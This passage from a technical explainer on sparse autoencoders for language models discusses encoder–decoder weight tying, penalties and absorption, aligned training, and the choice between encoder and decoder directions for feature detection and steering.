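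That comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder, because they had no valid description. All 300 from the other autoencoder had one. If we count those 115 as failures, the penalised autoencoder's rate falls to 8.0%. That may be too harsh, since nobody steered with them, but the doubling applies only to latents that a researcher could describe.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary that the penalty produces. At $k = 40$, the remaining decoder directions overlapped about as much as those in the unpenalised autoencoder, so less overlap can't explain the better steering. They didn't train an unpenalised autoencoder with about 1,700 latents, which would be the natural test.

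### A penalty on the difference

An L2 penalty on the encoder can also pull it towards the decoder. For a unit-length $d_i$,

$$\lVert e_i - d_i \rVert^2 = \lVert e_i \rVert^2 - 2\,e_i \cdot d_i + 1$$

If the latent's response to its own direction stays at the correct value, $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$, the right-hand side is $\lVert e_i \rVert^2 - 1$. Shortening the encoder row is then the same as bringing it closer to the decoder column. But an L2 penalty doesn't keep the response at 1, and the easiest way to shorten the row of a little-used latent is to shrink it to zero. The penalty also doesn't reliably align the encoder with the decoder, since Jedryszek and Crook found that it generally lowered the cosine between them in BatchTopK autoencoders.

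A more direct approach is to penalise the difference between the weights by adding $\mu \sum_i \lVert e_i - d_i \rVert^2$ to the loss. With $\mu = 0$ the weights are untied, and as $\mu$ grows they approach full tying. The penalty pulls an unused latent's encoder row towards its decoder column rather than towards zero, and the latent might then start firing again.

The researchers who ran the October 2024 toy experiments on absorption proposed a penalty that would encourage the encoder and decoder weights to be similar but allow slight asymmetries. They also suggested training the encoder separately in a second run. They had tested neither idea, and no one seems to have published a test of the penalty since. Their follow-up, *Broken Latents*, tried full tying on a language model instead.

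In the earlier parent-and-child example, partial absorption of size $\delta$ subtracts $\delta q$ from the parent's encoder and adds $\delta p$ to the child's decoder. For small $\delta$, this reduces the sparsity penalty by about $\lambda P \delta$, where $P$ is the fraction of inputs that contain the child. With unit-length decoder columns, the squared differences for the two latents add up to exactly $2\delta^2$, so the new penalty increases by $2\mu\delta^2$.

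When $\delta$ is small enough, a decrease in the loss proportional to $\delta$ always exceeds an increase proportional to $\delta^2$, so the penalty would weaken absorption without eliminating it. If $\mu = \lambda P$, the loss is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.2$, so the parent latent fires at 0.8 rather than 0 when the child is present. Penalising the unsquared distance $\lVert e_i - d_i \rVert$ would add $2\mu\delta$ to the loss and prevent this kind of absorption completely once $\mu$ reaches $\lambda P / 2$.

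Either penalty would also discourage useful differences. In the two-feature example, the encoder has to move from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.75)$ to cancel interference, and the penalty increases with that distance too. A value of $\mu$ that prevents absorption for one pair of latents could stop another pair from separating their features, and we couldn't tell which had happened from the training loss alone.

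### Fixing the response but not the direction

Brzozowski and Chung use a constraint instead of a penalty. Their aligned training keeps $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for every latent but lets the encoder turn. It gives each latent a freely trained vector $v_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$e_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\; d_i$$

The second term corrects the part of $v_i$ along the decoder direction and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. For example, if $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $v_i = (0.3, -0.75)$, the result is $(1, -0.75)$, the encoder row that cancels interference in the two-feature example.

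On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training gave better reconstructions than standard training at matched sparsity, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In the smallest dictionaries, about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU autoencoders, and aligned training reduced this to nearly zero. This is probably because every latent responds positively to its own decoder direction throughout aligned training, whereas tied initialisation guarantees this only at the start. Decoders from different seeds were also more similar with aligned training.

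The paper's side comparison with fully tied weights helps answer the earlier question of whether tied encoders do worse because their rows must point in the same direction as the decoder columns or because their rows have a fixed length. Brzozowski and Chung let decoder columns vary in length, apparently including those in the tied autoencoders. A tied column of length $L$ behaves like a unit-length column read by an encoder row of length $L^2$, so these tied latents could adjust their sensitivity. They still reconstructed worse, which suggests that the constraint on direction matters.

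Costa and Tolooshams also analyse tied directions with adjustable encoder lengths, and their equation shows why adjusting length corrects interference less well than adjusting direction. When both features in the two-feature example are present, shortening the encoder row to 0.625 corrects the tied reading from 1.6 to 1, but it also lowers the reading for the first feature alone from 1 to 0.625. Changing the length can correct the interference properly only if the features nearly always occur together in similar proportions.

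Aligned training still allows absorption. In the fully absorbed solution for the parent and child, each latent's encoder and decoder already have a dot product of 1, so the solution satisfies the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung report no absorption rates, and we can't infer from their better reconstruction scores whether their latents have fewer hidden exceptions.

### Which direction to use for detection and steering

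Users of an autoencoder with untied weights have to choose between two directions for each latent. They can detect a feature with the latent's activation, which is computed using the encoder direction, the bias and any threshold. They can steer the model towards the feature by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the model's activations.

In the two-feature example, using the first feature's decoder direction to detect it gives a false reading of 0.6 when only the second feature is present. The encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ avoids this error, but it equals $1.56\,d_1 - 0.94\,d_2$, so steering along it would add the first feature and also subtract some of the second.

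Brzozowski and Chung describe the encoder as the usual choice for detecting concepts and the decoder as the usual choice for steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steers by adding a multiple of the unit-length decoder direction at every token, and uses random directions of the same size as a control.

Liu and Deng provide causal evidence that decoder directions predict what a latent does. They used each decoder direction to predict which output token the latent promotes, then removed the latent's contribution from the model's activations. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the predicted token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the contribution of another latent with a similar decoder length, at the same position, changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. They tested latents with clear token meanings, so the effect may be smaller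 for others. They also didn't test encoder directions, and comparing steering along encoder and decoder directions would give stronger evidence for the usual choice of decoder directions.

Liu and Deng also found that a latent's effect on the model's output can differ from what its activating inputs suggest. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder directions match a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions match a coherent group of output tokens. By the last layer, over half the decoder directions do, and the share of encoder directions that match a coherent group of input tokens is negligible. A description of an early-layer latent based on the text that activates it may therefore poorly predict the effect of steering with that latent.

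Choosing the decoder direction for steering isn't enough if the latent is a poor choice. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates latents that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and steers with the second kind. It attributes the weak steering results of some earlier studies to their choice of latents. A user can check a candidate latent by steering with it at several strengths and comparing the resulting text with text produced by steering with random directions of equal size.
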